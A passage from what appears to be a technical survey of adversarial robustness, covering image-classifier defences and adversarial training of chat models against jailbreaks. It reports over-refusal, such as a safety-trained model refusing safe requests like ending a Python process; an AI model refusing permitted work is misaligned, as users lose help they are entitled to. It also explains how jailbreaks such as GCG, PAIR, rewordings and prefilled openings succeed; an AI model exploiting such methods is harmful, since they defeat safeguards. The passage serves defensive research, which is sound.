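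Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, keep a single network and add a penalty to its loss. For each picture, the penalty measures how far an attack can move the network's logits (the raw class scores it turns into probabilities) from their values on the clean picture. They prove that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of these distances for the two attacks, plus a small allowance for the limited sample. The two losses must therefore be similar if neither attack can move the logits far.

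The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES, but uses the straight-line distance between logits instead of the divergence between probabilities. Dai and colleagues applied it both in the initial 100 epochs of training and in the 10 epochs of fine-tuning after each new attack. For a sequence of ℓ2 changes, warping and recolouring, it improved accuracy under the worst of the three by 5.48%. Penalising the effect of random noise instead took less compute and helped in the initial training, but preserving old defences during fine-tuning required the adversarial version.

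### Why robustness can need more examples

A network can fail on new pictures even when it faces only the attack it trained on. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires many more. Each example is the average picture for its class plus random noise, and the average for one class is the negative of the other's.

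Suppose there are 10,000 inputs, each averaging +1 or −1, with noise of standard deviation 5. A linear classifier can use one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. On a new clean input, its margin averages 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. As in the earlier linear example, an ℓ∞ attack reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attack with ε = 0.5 reduces the margin by about 20,300, so the classifier is almost always wrong.

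The noise in the weights mostly cancels out on clean inputs, so it does little harm there, but the attacker can exploit all of it. Averaging 25 examples reduces this noise from 5 to 1 and the sum of absolute weights to about 11,700. The same attack then removes only about 5,800 of the 10,000, and the classifier is almost always right again.

In the general version, the noise increases with the number of inputs, *d*, so that one example remains just enough for ordinary accuracy. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy then grows roughly as ε²√*d*, so 100 times as many inputs require about 10 times as many examples to resist an attack of the same size. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With too few examples, every method has an expected robust accuracy of about 50%, the same as guessing.

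How much extra data a developer needs depends on the problem. In a second construction, every input is either +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each input to +1 or −1 removes small attacks completely, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. Schmidt and colleagues think this helps explain why networks reached about 90% robust accuracy on handwritten digits, which are mostly pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, their network fitted nearly all the attacked training pictures but classified only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly.

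### Why resistant chat models fail on simple rewordings

This problem is worse for chat models because people can phrase the same request in so many ways. A model may resist an optimised string of tokens but still answer when the user puts the request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues attributed this to the training data. The inner loop searches thoroughly, but only near the prompts in a small, fixed collection, and a past-tense version may be far from all of them.

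Attack prompts can be model-specific or data-specific. Model-specific prompts, such as the strings GCG finds, exploit the peculiarities of one model and would rarely be followed by a harmful answer in ordinary text. Data-specific prompts are natural wordings that are followed by such answers in ordinary text. Models learn from much of the same text, so a data-specific prompt that works on one often works on others. Earlier adversarial training concentrated on model-specific prompts.

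Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to find natural prompts that could have led to a given harmful answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a passage, so they give it the answer with the prompt left blank, and it fills in possible prompts. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this because it writes from left to right.

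DAT used the model LLaDA to generate 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful tasks. It ran each prompt on the chat model to be protected, used a judge model to score the answers for harm, and kept the 16 most effective prompts for each task. Training then applied the embedding attack from CAT to these 1,600 prompts. DAT therefore covers varied wordings and the region around each one in embedding space.

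### What the bound for DAT guarantees

Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train on generated prompts:

$$\big|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

Each *R* is the average loss under attack, on either real or generated prompts, and *M* is the largest size the loss can have. Here ε measures how much the diffusion model's prompts for a harmful answer differ from real ones, not the size of an attack. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of prompts, averaged over harmful answers.

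For example, let the loss be 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, so *M* is 1. If ε is 0.05, the success rates on real and generated prompts differ by at most 10 percentage points. If attacks succeed on 12% of generated prompts, they would then succeed on at most 22% of real ones. But if ε is 0.5 or more, the bound is at least 100 points, which any two success rates satisfy.

The bound depends mostly on the fidelity assumption, that ε is small, which is hard to check because nobody has the real distribution of harmful prompts to compare with. The training also departs from the theorem. Keeping only the most effective prompts changes their distribution, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs from the loss, so it has no upper limit. The bound is a reasonable argument for seeking realistic prompts, but it isn't a guarantee about the finished model.

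### How well DAT works

Hu and colleagues tested their models on 100 other harmful tasks. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered versions of a request, and Inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. XSTest contains safe requests that sound dangerous, so a lower figure in the last column means more over-refusal. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Training method | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
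|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT more than halves the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeds, with about the same over-refusal as CAT. The result for diffusion prompts alone shows that varied wording can't replace the embedding attack. On the larger Qwen2.5 14B model, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of tasks after DAT and on 75% after MixAT.

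Almost all of the advantage comes from Inpainting, which produces its prompts in much the same way as DAT's training data, though for different tasks. CAT does slightly better against GCG. The main comparison also includes no past-tense or translation attacks, although failures against those attacks motivated the method. Experiments that varied the training data give better evidence for the general idea. Training on 16 generated prompts per task instead of 1 reduced Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. The quality of the prompts also mattered. A model trained on the 16 least effective prompts per task resisted Inpainting on only 39% of tasks, compared with 46% for a model trained on one good prompt per task.

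*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) later retested the released DAT models. Most of the results agreed with those of Hu and colleagues, but its version of PAIR, the rewording attack, was much stronger. It succeeded on 35% of tasks against the Qwen model, where Hu and colleagues had measured 0%. The share of tasks broken by at least one attack rose from 18% to 44% on Qwen and from 36% to 47% on Llama.

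### Whether a model can turn back after it starts to comply

A chat model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Refusing at the start is therefore a separate ability from stopping after a harmful answer has begun. An attacker who can prefill the first words of the answer skips the point at which the model would normally refuse.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues define the recovery probability as the chance that a model will go on to refuse, given the request and the answer so far. Consider a model that opens with a refusal 99% of the time and sticks to it. If it starts to comply, it turns back only 5% of the time. Its overall refusal rate on ordinary attempts is

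$$0.99+0.01\times0.05=0.9905$$

or 99.05%. If an attacker forces a compliant opening, the rate is 5%. Now suppose training raises the recovery probability to 90%. The refusal rate with a forced opening rises to 90%, but the ordinary rate only goes from 99.05% to 99.9%. A test with a few hundred ordinary requests could easily miss the difference.

Training on fixed refusals does not determine the recovery probability. If the target answer is "Sorry, I can't do that," the loss depends only on the probability the model gives each token of that answer after the ones before it, not on what the model would write after "Sure, here is". Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from such an opening and the other never does. The two models' ordinary refusal rates differ by at most the chance of reaching that opening, which is one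 percentage point in the example.

DAT also lowers the probability of a particular harmful answer, but this isn't enough either. At each point in that answer, the loss makes the next token less likely but doesn't determine what replaces it, so the model could switch to a refusal or to another harmful phrasing.

The proofs assume that a model's behaviour after one opening can change independently of its behaviour after another. In a real network the same weights produce both, so training on refusals may still improve recovery. The result covers only what the loss requires, so experiments are needed to show what a network learns.

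In experiments, the DAT version of Qwen almost always refused harmful requests at the start of its answer. When it continued from the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, it no longer refused directly. It usually stopped abruptly or repeated meaningless tokens, and only occasionally complied. The model had apparently learned one stock refusal, which made up 99.66% of its answers to plain harmful requests.

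### Learning from the model's own safe answers

Adversarial self-distillation (ASD), which Akhondzadeh and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the model on the openings it actually produces under attack. It uses two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. One round goes as follows:

1. Several attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Inpainting, search for prompts that make the current model give harmful answers.
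2. The student receives an attacked prompt and writes an answer.
3. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed during the round, receives the original request without the attack. It also receives the student's answer, one token at a time, and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
4. If a judge model finds the answer harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
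5. The updated student becomes both student and teacher for the next round, with new attacks.

The student's harmful answers supply the compliant openings it needs to learn from. The teacher sees a plainly harmful request, so it is more likely to switch to refusing. Training leaves out requests that the teacher doesn't refuse. For Llama, the teacher was also told that the request was harmful and that it must refuse.

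The loss at each position is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities, *p*, and the teacher's, *q*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over possible next tokens *v*. Suppose there are only two, one that continues a harmful answer and one that begins a refusal. If the student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 1.15. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence falls to 0.03. The penalty is heaviest on tokens with a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher, which under attack are mostly the harmful ones.

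Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that the recovery probabilities of student and teacher differ by at most √(*K*/2), where *K* is the expected total divergence over the rest of the answer. If *K* is 0.02, the difference is at most 10 percentage points, so if the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. The bound is useless if *K* reaches 2 or if the teacher itself fails to recover. Training takes several shortcuts, such as tracking only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens separately, so a small training loss doesn't prove that *K* is small.

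ASD also needs a retain set of ordinary requests. The student answers them, and the same loss keeps its probabilities close to the teacher's. One round of training without the retain set made Llama refuse every safe request in XSTest, whereas the model trained with it still answered 75.6% of them.

### Results and remaining over-refusal

Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful tasks. For the "repeated request" column, they sent the model each plain request 1,000 times and counted a task as broken if any answer was harmful.

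| Model and training | PAIR | Inpainting | Repeated request | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 92% | 98% | 29% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 35% | 11% | 1% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ASD | 3% | 11% | 1% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT then ASD | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 70% | 99% | 37% | 100% | 80.0% |
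| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 38% | 15% | 0% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | 0% | 0% | 5% | 8% | 44.0% |

ASD resists the whole set of attacks much better than DAT on both models, though on Qwen the difference comes largely from PAIR. On Llama, repeating the request worked more often after ASD than after DAT.

ASD-trained Qwen refused more often than the DAT version after forced openings of every length tested. But on Llama, both versions complied 9% of the time after eight forced tokens, and the DAT version gave more explicit refusals (16% compared with 6%). So better recovery from forced openings can't explain ASD's lower attack success rate on Llama.

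The largest drawback is over-refusal. After ASD, Qwen answered only 31.2% of the safe requests in XSTest, down from 84.0%. It refused 64% of those with figurative language, up from 4%, and often seemed to react to words such as "kill". In one case it called ending a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing so. XSTest exaggerates the effect on everyday use because all of its safe requests resemble harmful ones, but the drop is still serious. The score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by only 0.7 points, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

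### Training reasoning models to recover

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so an attacker can supply the start of the reasoning as well as the start of the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model and made larger models continue from them. The share of harmful requests that one 32-billion-weight model answered safely fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. When the small model continued from the large model's safer reasoning, its own share rose from 14.0% to 51.1%.

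The RECAP method uses reinforcement learning to teach recovery directly. For some harmful requests, the training program inserts unsafe reasoning from another model. For some harmless ones, it inserts reasoning that leads towards a refusal. The model continues from there and receives a reward based on its final answer, so following the inserted reasoning usually earns little. Training changes the probabilities only of the tokens the model itself wrote.

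Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with DAPO, which uses the same kind of reinforcement learning but without the inserted reasoning. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first three columns of figures show the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer, and the last shows a helpfulness score on XSTest.

| Training | Plain request | Flawed reasoning inserted | Jailbreak prompts | XSTest |
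|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.1% | 24.4% | 90.4 |
| DAPO | 96.8% | 79.2% | 72.9% | 78.0 |
| RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% | 88.8% | 91.9 |

DAPO looks almost as safe as RECAP on plain requests but falls well behind when testers insert flawed reasoning, much as in the worked example. It also falls behind on jailbreak prompts, even though testers inserted no reasoning there. When an attacker told the model to start again and inserted the same reasoning three times, RECAP still answered safely 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DAPO. Scores on mathematics problems didn't fall.

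The inserted reasoning has to be flawed for this to work. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning instead, the model did worse than with no inserted reasoning, presumably because it could earn the reward just by continuing what it was given. Inserting flawed reasoning into every harmful request also worked less well than inserting it into half of them, since the model then got no practice at starting safely by itself.

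RECAP avoided the over-refusal that remains with ASD, although their models and scoring differ too much for a reliable direct comparison. One likely reason is that RECAP trains the model in both kinds of recovery and rewards helpful answers to harmless requests, while ASD's retain set only discourages the model from changing. When Peng and colleagues inserted reasoning only into harmful requests, helpfulness fell as they inserted it more often.

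ASD has the advantage of updating its attacks against the current model, which makes it adversarial training in the full sense. RECAP takes its flawed reasoning from other models and doesn't adapt it to the model being trained. Some of RECAP's benefit still carries over to attacks on the prompt. Against GCG, which was not used in RECAP's training, the Llama model trained with RECAP answered safely 88.1% of the time, compared with 71.0% after DAPO. It still gave unsafe answers 15% to 21% of the time when requests were disguised as unfinished code.

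## Why a separate stage can follow adversarial training

Adversarial training changes only the values of a network's weights. The trained network has the same layers and operations as an ordinary one, so a developer can modify it in the same ways, such as by retraining some of the weights, inserting an operation between two layers, or combining its output with another network's. It stays robust only if the modification doesn't alter whatever its robustness depends on.

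The linear classifier worked by hand earlier shows how a later stage can either preserve or remove robustness. With weights (0, 0, 0.5) and inputs (0.3, −0.2, 0.4), its margin is 0.2 on the clean input and 0.05 under the worst attack at ε = 0.3. If a later stage raises the first weight from 0 to 0.2, the clean margin rises to 0.26 and the worst-case margin stays at 0.05. If it instead changes the second weight from 0 to −1, the clean margin rises to 0.4, so a developer who looked only at clean inputs would prefer this change, but the worst-case margin falls to −0.05 and the attack succeeds.

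In a deep network, nobody can identify the harmful changes this way by inspecting the weights. Researchers have instead tried measuring which layers matter, freezing all the weights, or continuing to attack the network while retraining it.

### Retraining the least critical layer

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, recover some clean accuracy by retraining a single layer. Their method, RiFT, has three steps:

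1. **Measure every layer.** The program attacks the training pictures with ten-step PGD. For each layer in turn, it freezes the rest of the network and searches for the change to that layer's weights that most increases the loss on the attacked pictures. The change can be at most a tenth of the layer's size, measured by the ℓ2 norm. The increase in loss is the layer's robust criticality.
2. **Retrain one layer.** The least critical layer trains on clean pictures for ten epochs with a low learning rate, while all other weights stay frozen.
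3. **Go part of the way back.** The program tries mixtures of the old and new weights, in steps of 5%. It keeps the one with the best clean accuracy among those that lose no more than about 0.1 points of robust accuracy. If a weight moved from 0.40 to 0.50 and the best mixture is 70% new, its final value is 0.47.

Layers differ in how much changing them reduces robust accuracy. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the worst change to one layer raised the loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to another raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all the network had.

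Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem about these measurements. Let *R* be the average loss under attack, θ the network's weights, and Δ a change to the weights θᵢ of layer *i*. The layer's robust criticality is

$$C_i=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le 0.1\,\|\theta_i\|}\big[R(\theta+\Delta)-R(\theta)\big]$$

By the theorem, retraining the layer within this limit raises the loss under attack by at most *Cᵢ*. This is because *Cᵢ* is the increase caused by the worst permitted change, and retraining within the limit produces one of the permitted changes. If the loss under attack starts at 1.20 and the layer's criticality *Cᵢ* is 0.09, the loss can't rise above 1.29.

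This doesn't guarantee that the finished network is robust, because step 2 ignores the limit. Zhu and colleagues let the layer's weights change freely and rely on step 3 to undo any damage, since the limit of a tenth is arbitrary and a larger change may be harmless. The measured criticality may also be too low, because the search for the worst weights is approximate and uses pictures that the program attacked only once, at the start. A real attacker would make new ones for the changed network. Finally, *R* covers only one threat model. A bound on the loss under small ℓ∞ changes doesn't limit the loss under rotations or fog.

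The case for RiFT therefore rests on experiments. These are the clean accuracies before and after, for three networks trained with PGD:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.46% → 83.44% | 57.10% → 58.74% | 49.10% → 50.61% |
| ResNet-34 | 84.23% → 85.41% | 58.67% → 60.88% | 50.96% → 52.54% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 87.41% → 87.89% | 62.35% → 64.56% | 52.78% → 55.31% |

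Robust accuracy barely changed (−0.02 to +0.10 points). Accuracy on pictures with ordinary noise, blur or bad weather rose by 1.5 to 1.8 points on average. RiFT also helped after other kinds of adversarial training, though only by about a third of a point after TRADES.

These gains are small compared with the accuracy lost to adversarial training. A WideResNet-34-10 trained normally gets about 95% on CIFAR-10, so RiFT recovered half a point of a gap of more than seven points. The true gains may be smaller, because Zhu and colleagues used test accuracy to choose which version of the retrained weights to keep. They also measured robustness only with ten-step PGD, which is a weak final test.

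They compared several choices of what to retrain, using the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Retrained part | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |
| A highly critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Two least critical layers | 83.41% | 52.47% |
| Five least critical layers | 83.70% | 52.35% |

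Clean accuracy improves by about the same amount whichever layer is retrained, but robustness is preserved only when it is the least critical layer. Retraining the two least critical layers together lowers robustness by more than a point, probably because the program measures each layer with all the others held fixed and so misses harm that arises only when both change.

The contrast is modest, and the choice of layer may not explain all of it. Step 3 would have rejected a loss of a full point, so the less robust versions evidently didn't go through the same selection. The theorem also leaves open whether retraining a critical layer does harm. On CIFAR-100, retraining a critical layer of the same kind of network improved both clean and robust accuracy.

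Zhu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leaves some of a network's capacity unused. They also found that clean and robust accuracy both rose as the weights began to move from their old values to the new ones, with robust accuracy gaining about 0.3 points. They take this as evidence against the view of Tsipras and colleagues that accurate and robust classifiers must learn different features. The result shows only that this particular network could still improve on both measures, whereas the proof by Tsipras and colleagues concerns the best possible classifiers on one constructed problem.

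### Blocking small variations in a frozen network

A later stage can also leave every weight alone and alter the numbers that pass between layers. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, do this with an operation that they insert before each activation function, the simple nonlinear step that follows most layers. The operation works separately on each channel, meaning one kind of feature that the network computes at every position in the picture. Each channel has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ over the training set. A feature value *a* then becomes

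$$a'=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and α is 0.2. The threshold is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the operation replaces every value from 0 to 0.2 with 0.1. A value of 0.35 passes through unchanged. An attack that moves a feature from 0.12 to 0.17 has no effect, because both values become 0.1.

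The separate stage is based on the idea that very common values carry little information, and that values near the mean are usually common. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on features that an attacker can easily exploit, but it doesn't remove them entirely. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the mean are mostly remnants of these features, which the network hardly uses but an attacker can still exploit.

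The operation is added after training because it would cut off much of the training signal if it were there from the start. Every value inside the blocked range gives the same output, so its gradient is zero, and many values lie near the mean. A developer could widen the range gradually during training, but would then need a schedule, and the network can't learn the width by gradient descent. With a finished network, the developer only has to pass the training set through once to get the means and standard deviations, then try several values of α. The pass took under two minutes on CIFAR-10 and about an hour and a half on ImageNet.

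Amini and colleagues applied MeanSparse to the most robust networks they could find on the public leaderboard and reported these results:

| Test setting | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 0.5 | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

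The effect depends on the width of the range. On another ImageNet network, α = 0.25 raised accuracy under a strong version of PGD from 52.24% to 53.92% and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. At α = 0.5, clean accuracy fell by nearly 12 points and robust accuracy fell by 9.

MeanSparse can add to the robustness a model gains from adversarial training, but it doesn't work without that training. On a ResNet-18 trained without it, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.0% before MeanSparse was applied and at most 0.01% afterwards.

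The zero gradients that would hamper training also hamper attacks, which might account for some of the apparent gain. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two checks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In one, with α = 0.2, accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. This suggests that zero gradients don't explain the whole gain, although Square Attack is fairly weak against this network.

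The second check was an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence. It runs 50 steps of PGD with a penalty for changing any feature that lies inside the blocked range on the clean picture. This steers the attack towards features that MeanSparse lets through. It did only slightly better than plain PGD:

| α | Clean accuracy | Plain PGD | Adaptive attack (strongest version) |
|---|---|---|---|
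| 0 (no MeanSparse) | 84.59% | 51.56% | 51.56% |
| 0.20 | 84.32% | 53.89% | 53.56% |
| 0.35 | 83.51% | 55.50% | 55.26% |

This attack rarely searches for ways to push a feature out of the blocked range, although a small push across the edge can change the output much more. In the worked example, moving a feature from 0.19 to 0.21 raises the output from 0.1 to 0.21, a change more than five times as large. The penalty applies to any movement of such features, so the attack mostly searches for ways around the blocked range.

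The best-known gain from MeanSparse disappeared when RobustBench corrected its figure for the CIFAR-10 network to 73.10%, which is below the 73.71% reported without MeanSparse. The other three gains came from the same standard test and may also shrink. MeanSparse is still a good example of how easily a developer can add a later stage, but it is poor evidence that this stage makes networks more robust.

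In *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a similar operation that sets small feature values to zero. The threshold in each layer is 1/256 of the largest value seen there on the training set. If the largest value is 12.8, everything between −0.05 and 0.05 becomes zero. They report that AutoAttack accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.70% on one CIFAR-10 network and from 42.67% to 44.00% on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracy slightly lower on both.

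Chen and colleagues base their argument on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a change to its input. Setting an input to zero has the same effect as deleting its column from the layer's weight matrix, which can't increase the constant. But the argument assumes that the set of zeroed inputs is fixed, and an attacker can push a value across the threshold, making the output jump as it does in MeanSparse. Chen and colleagues report that their method held up against adaptive and transferred attacks. After the correction to MeanSparse, gains of about one point from this kind of operation need particularly strong tests.

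### Pairing a robust network with an accurate one

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, leave the weights of the robust network alone and combine its answers with those of an ordinary, more accurate one:

$$p_{\text{mix}}=(1-r)\,p_{\text{accurate}}+r\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

Each *p* is a list of class probabilities, and *r*, which is at least one half, is the weight given to the robust network's probabilities. The combination can work even though the ordinary network gets almost everything wrong under attack, because robust networks tend to be much more confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes, on both clean and attacked pictures. The ordinary network can therefore correct the robust network's mistakes on clean pictures, where the robust network's confidence is usually low, while the robust network is often confident enough in its correct answers on attacked pictures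 to override the ordinary network.

Ordinary networks have the opposite habit. Under attack, they can be more confident in a wrong answer than in a right answer on a clean picture. Bai and colleagues therefore ignore the accurate network's confidence and give its whole vote to its first choice. Here is how this works for a picture of a cat when *r* is 0.6:

| Situation | Accurate network | Robust network | Mixture | Answer |
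|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | cat | cat 0.40, dog 0.45 | cat 0.64, dog 0.27 | cat |
| Attacked, robust network confident | dog | cat 0.90, dog 0.05 | cat 0.54, dog 0.43 | cat |
| Attacked, robust network less sure | dog | cat 0.70, dog 0.20 | cat 0.42, dog 0.52 | dog, wrong |

In the last case, the robust network is right but the accurate network outweighs it, so the mixture is wrong. The mixture is always right if the robust network's lead for the correct class over every other class is more than (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 0.67 here. A lead that large is enough even when the accurate network puts all its probability on the strongest wrong class. If the lead stays above this level under every permitted attack, the mixture is provably robust on that picture. In practice, running an attack can only estimate how small the lead might become.

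Bai and colleagues widen the difference in confidence before they mix the outputs. They rescale the robust network's logits, push the low ones towards zero, and raise the results to a power. This makes confident answers more confident and uncertain ones less so, almost always without changing the robust network's first choice. To choose the three settings and *r*, the program attacks the robust network on about a thousand pictures, then tries 512 combinations of the settings and calculates the best *r* for each. It keeps the combination that lets the accurate network correct the most mistakes on clean pictures while preserving a chosen share of the robust answers. The attack took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and three hours for ImageNet on one GPU. Trying the combinations took under ten seconds on a laptop.

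On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raised clean accuracy by 7.86 points, to 83.08%, and lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points, to 41.80%. The clean-accuracy gain closes over a third of the gap between the robust network and the best ordinary CIFAR-100 model, far more than RiFT closes by retraining a layer. MixedNUTS also reached 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

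The method's main drawback is that both networks have to run on every picture. It also gives attackers a new option, because they can try to fool the accurate network while reducing the robust network's confidence, without having to change the robust network's answer. The accurate network's all-or-nothing vote has no useful gradient, so testing with a standard attack could easily overstate robustness here too. Bai and colleagues built stronger versions of AutoAttack to get around this, and their figures come from those attacks. The small loss of robust accuracy is also more believable than a gain would be, because the method isn't designed to correct the robust network's mistakes under attack.

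A developer can replace the accurate network with a better one without repeating the search for the settings. They can also adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy after deployment by changing *r*.

### Quick fine-tuning against other kinds of attack

A later stage can safely change all the weights if it keeps training the network on adversarial examples, at least for the attacks it includes. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, start with a network trained against one kind of perturbation and extend its protection to others. This takes three epochs on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, far less than training from scratch.

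Croce and Hein want protection against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes together. Running all three attacks on every image, as Tramèr and Boneh did, takes about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein use only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks and run just one of them on each batch, so an epoch takes about as long as in ordinary adversarial training.

Training can leave out the ℓ2 attack because of the geometry of the three limits. A linear classifier that is right at two points is also right everywhere on the straight line between them. If it resists every permitted ℓ∞ change and every permitted ℓ1 change, it also resists all mixtures of the two. With limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 12 for ℓ1, these mixtures include every change with an ℓ2 size of up to about 0.6, more than the usual limit of 0.5. Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only a guide, but ℓ2 robustness did improve in the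 experiments.

The program chooses between the two attacks according to the network's error rate against each. If the error rate is 90% under ℓ1 and 30% under ℓ∞, the program uses the ℓ1 attack on three quarters of the batches, so most of the short training time goes to the attack the network handles worse.

The results for a very large CIFAR-10 network, originally trained against ℓ∞, show both the benefit and the cost:

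| Later stage (3 epochs) | Under ℓ∞ | Under ℓ2 | Under ℓ1 | Under the worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks | 54.3% | 78.2% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| ℓ2 attacks only | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% | at most 34.0% |
| ℓ1 attacks only | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% | at most 33.9% |

Combined fine-tuning raises the worst-case figure from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowers the original ℓ∞ robustness by 11.3 points. When the later stage uses only ℓ1 attacks, the model loses about half of its ℓ∞ robustness after three epochs, which is another case of catastrophic forgetting.

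The choice of starting network still matters. Three epochs of combined fine-tuning on a small, adversarially trained network gave 42.2% accuracy under the worst of the three attacks, close to the 42.4% from full training against both. Croce and Hein report that the same short fine-tuning of an ordinary network gave uncompetitive robustness and low clean accuracy. The network evidently learned something in the earlier adversarial training that also helped against other attacks, including ones it had barely resisted.

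One epoch of the same approach on ImageNet also raised a transformer's accuracy under the worst of the three attacks, from 2.7% to 26.7%. However, its ℓ∞ robustness fell from 41.7% to 36.4%, and its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%.

### Losing robustness when the task changes

Developers often take a network trained on a large dataset and fine-tune it for a smaller task. Robust networks are good starting points for this. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) compared robust and ordinary networks on 12 classification tasks and on finding and outlining objects in pictures. After fine-tuning, the robust networks did as well or better, even though they had been less accurate on ImageNet itself. These results are for accuracy on the new task, though, and an accurate fine-tuned network may have kept little of its robustness.

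*CARTL* (2021) measured clean and robust accuracy while varying how many layers of an adversarially trained network were fine-tuned on a new task. It adapted one network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and another from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. It first fine-tuned only the last few layers, then repeated the experiment with more and more layers, and tested the results with 100-step PGD. Fine-tuning too few layers left the network inaccurate on the new task, which also limited its robust accuracy, since an image misclassified without an attack also counts as an error under attack. Fine-tuning a few more layers raised both accuracies. Beyond that point, clean accuracy kept rising while robust accuracy dropped quickly and ended up negligible.

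In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues had earlier retrained the last blocks of layers on the original task instead. The difference in task probably matters a lot. When Zhu and colleagues retrained all of a network's layers on clean pictures from its original task, the network lost only about one point of robust accuracy. A new task requires larger changes to the features, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't favour features that resist attack. But the two experiments also used different networks and training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the task.

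The results in *CARTL* support freezing the early layers and retraining only as many later layers as the new task needs. Choosing that number requires testing robust accuracy, because clean accuracy keeps improving after robustness is lost.

### Weaknesses created by compression

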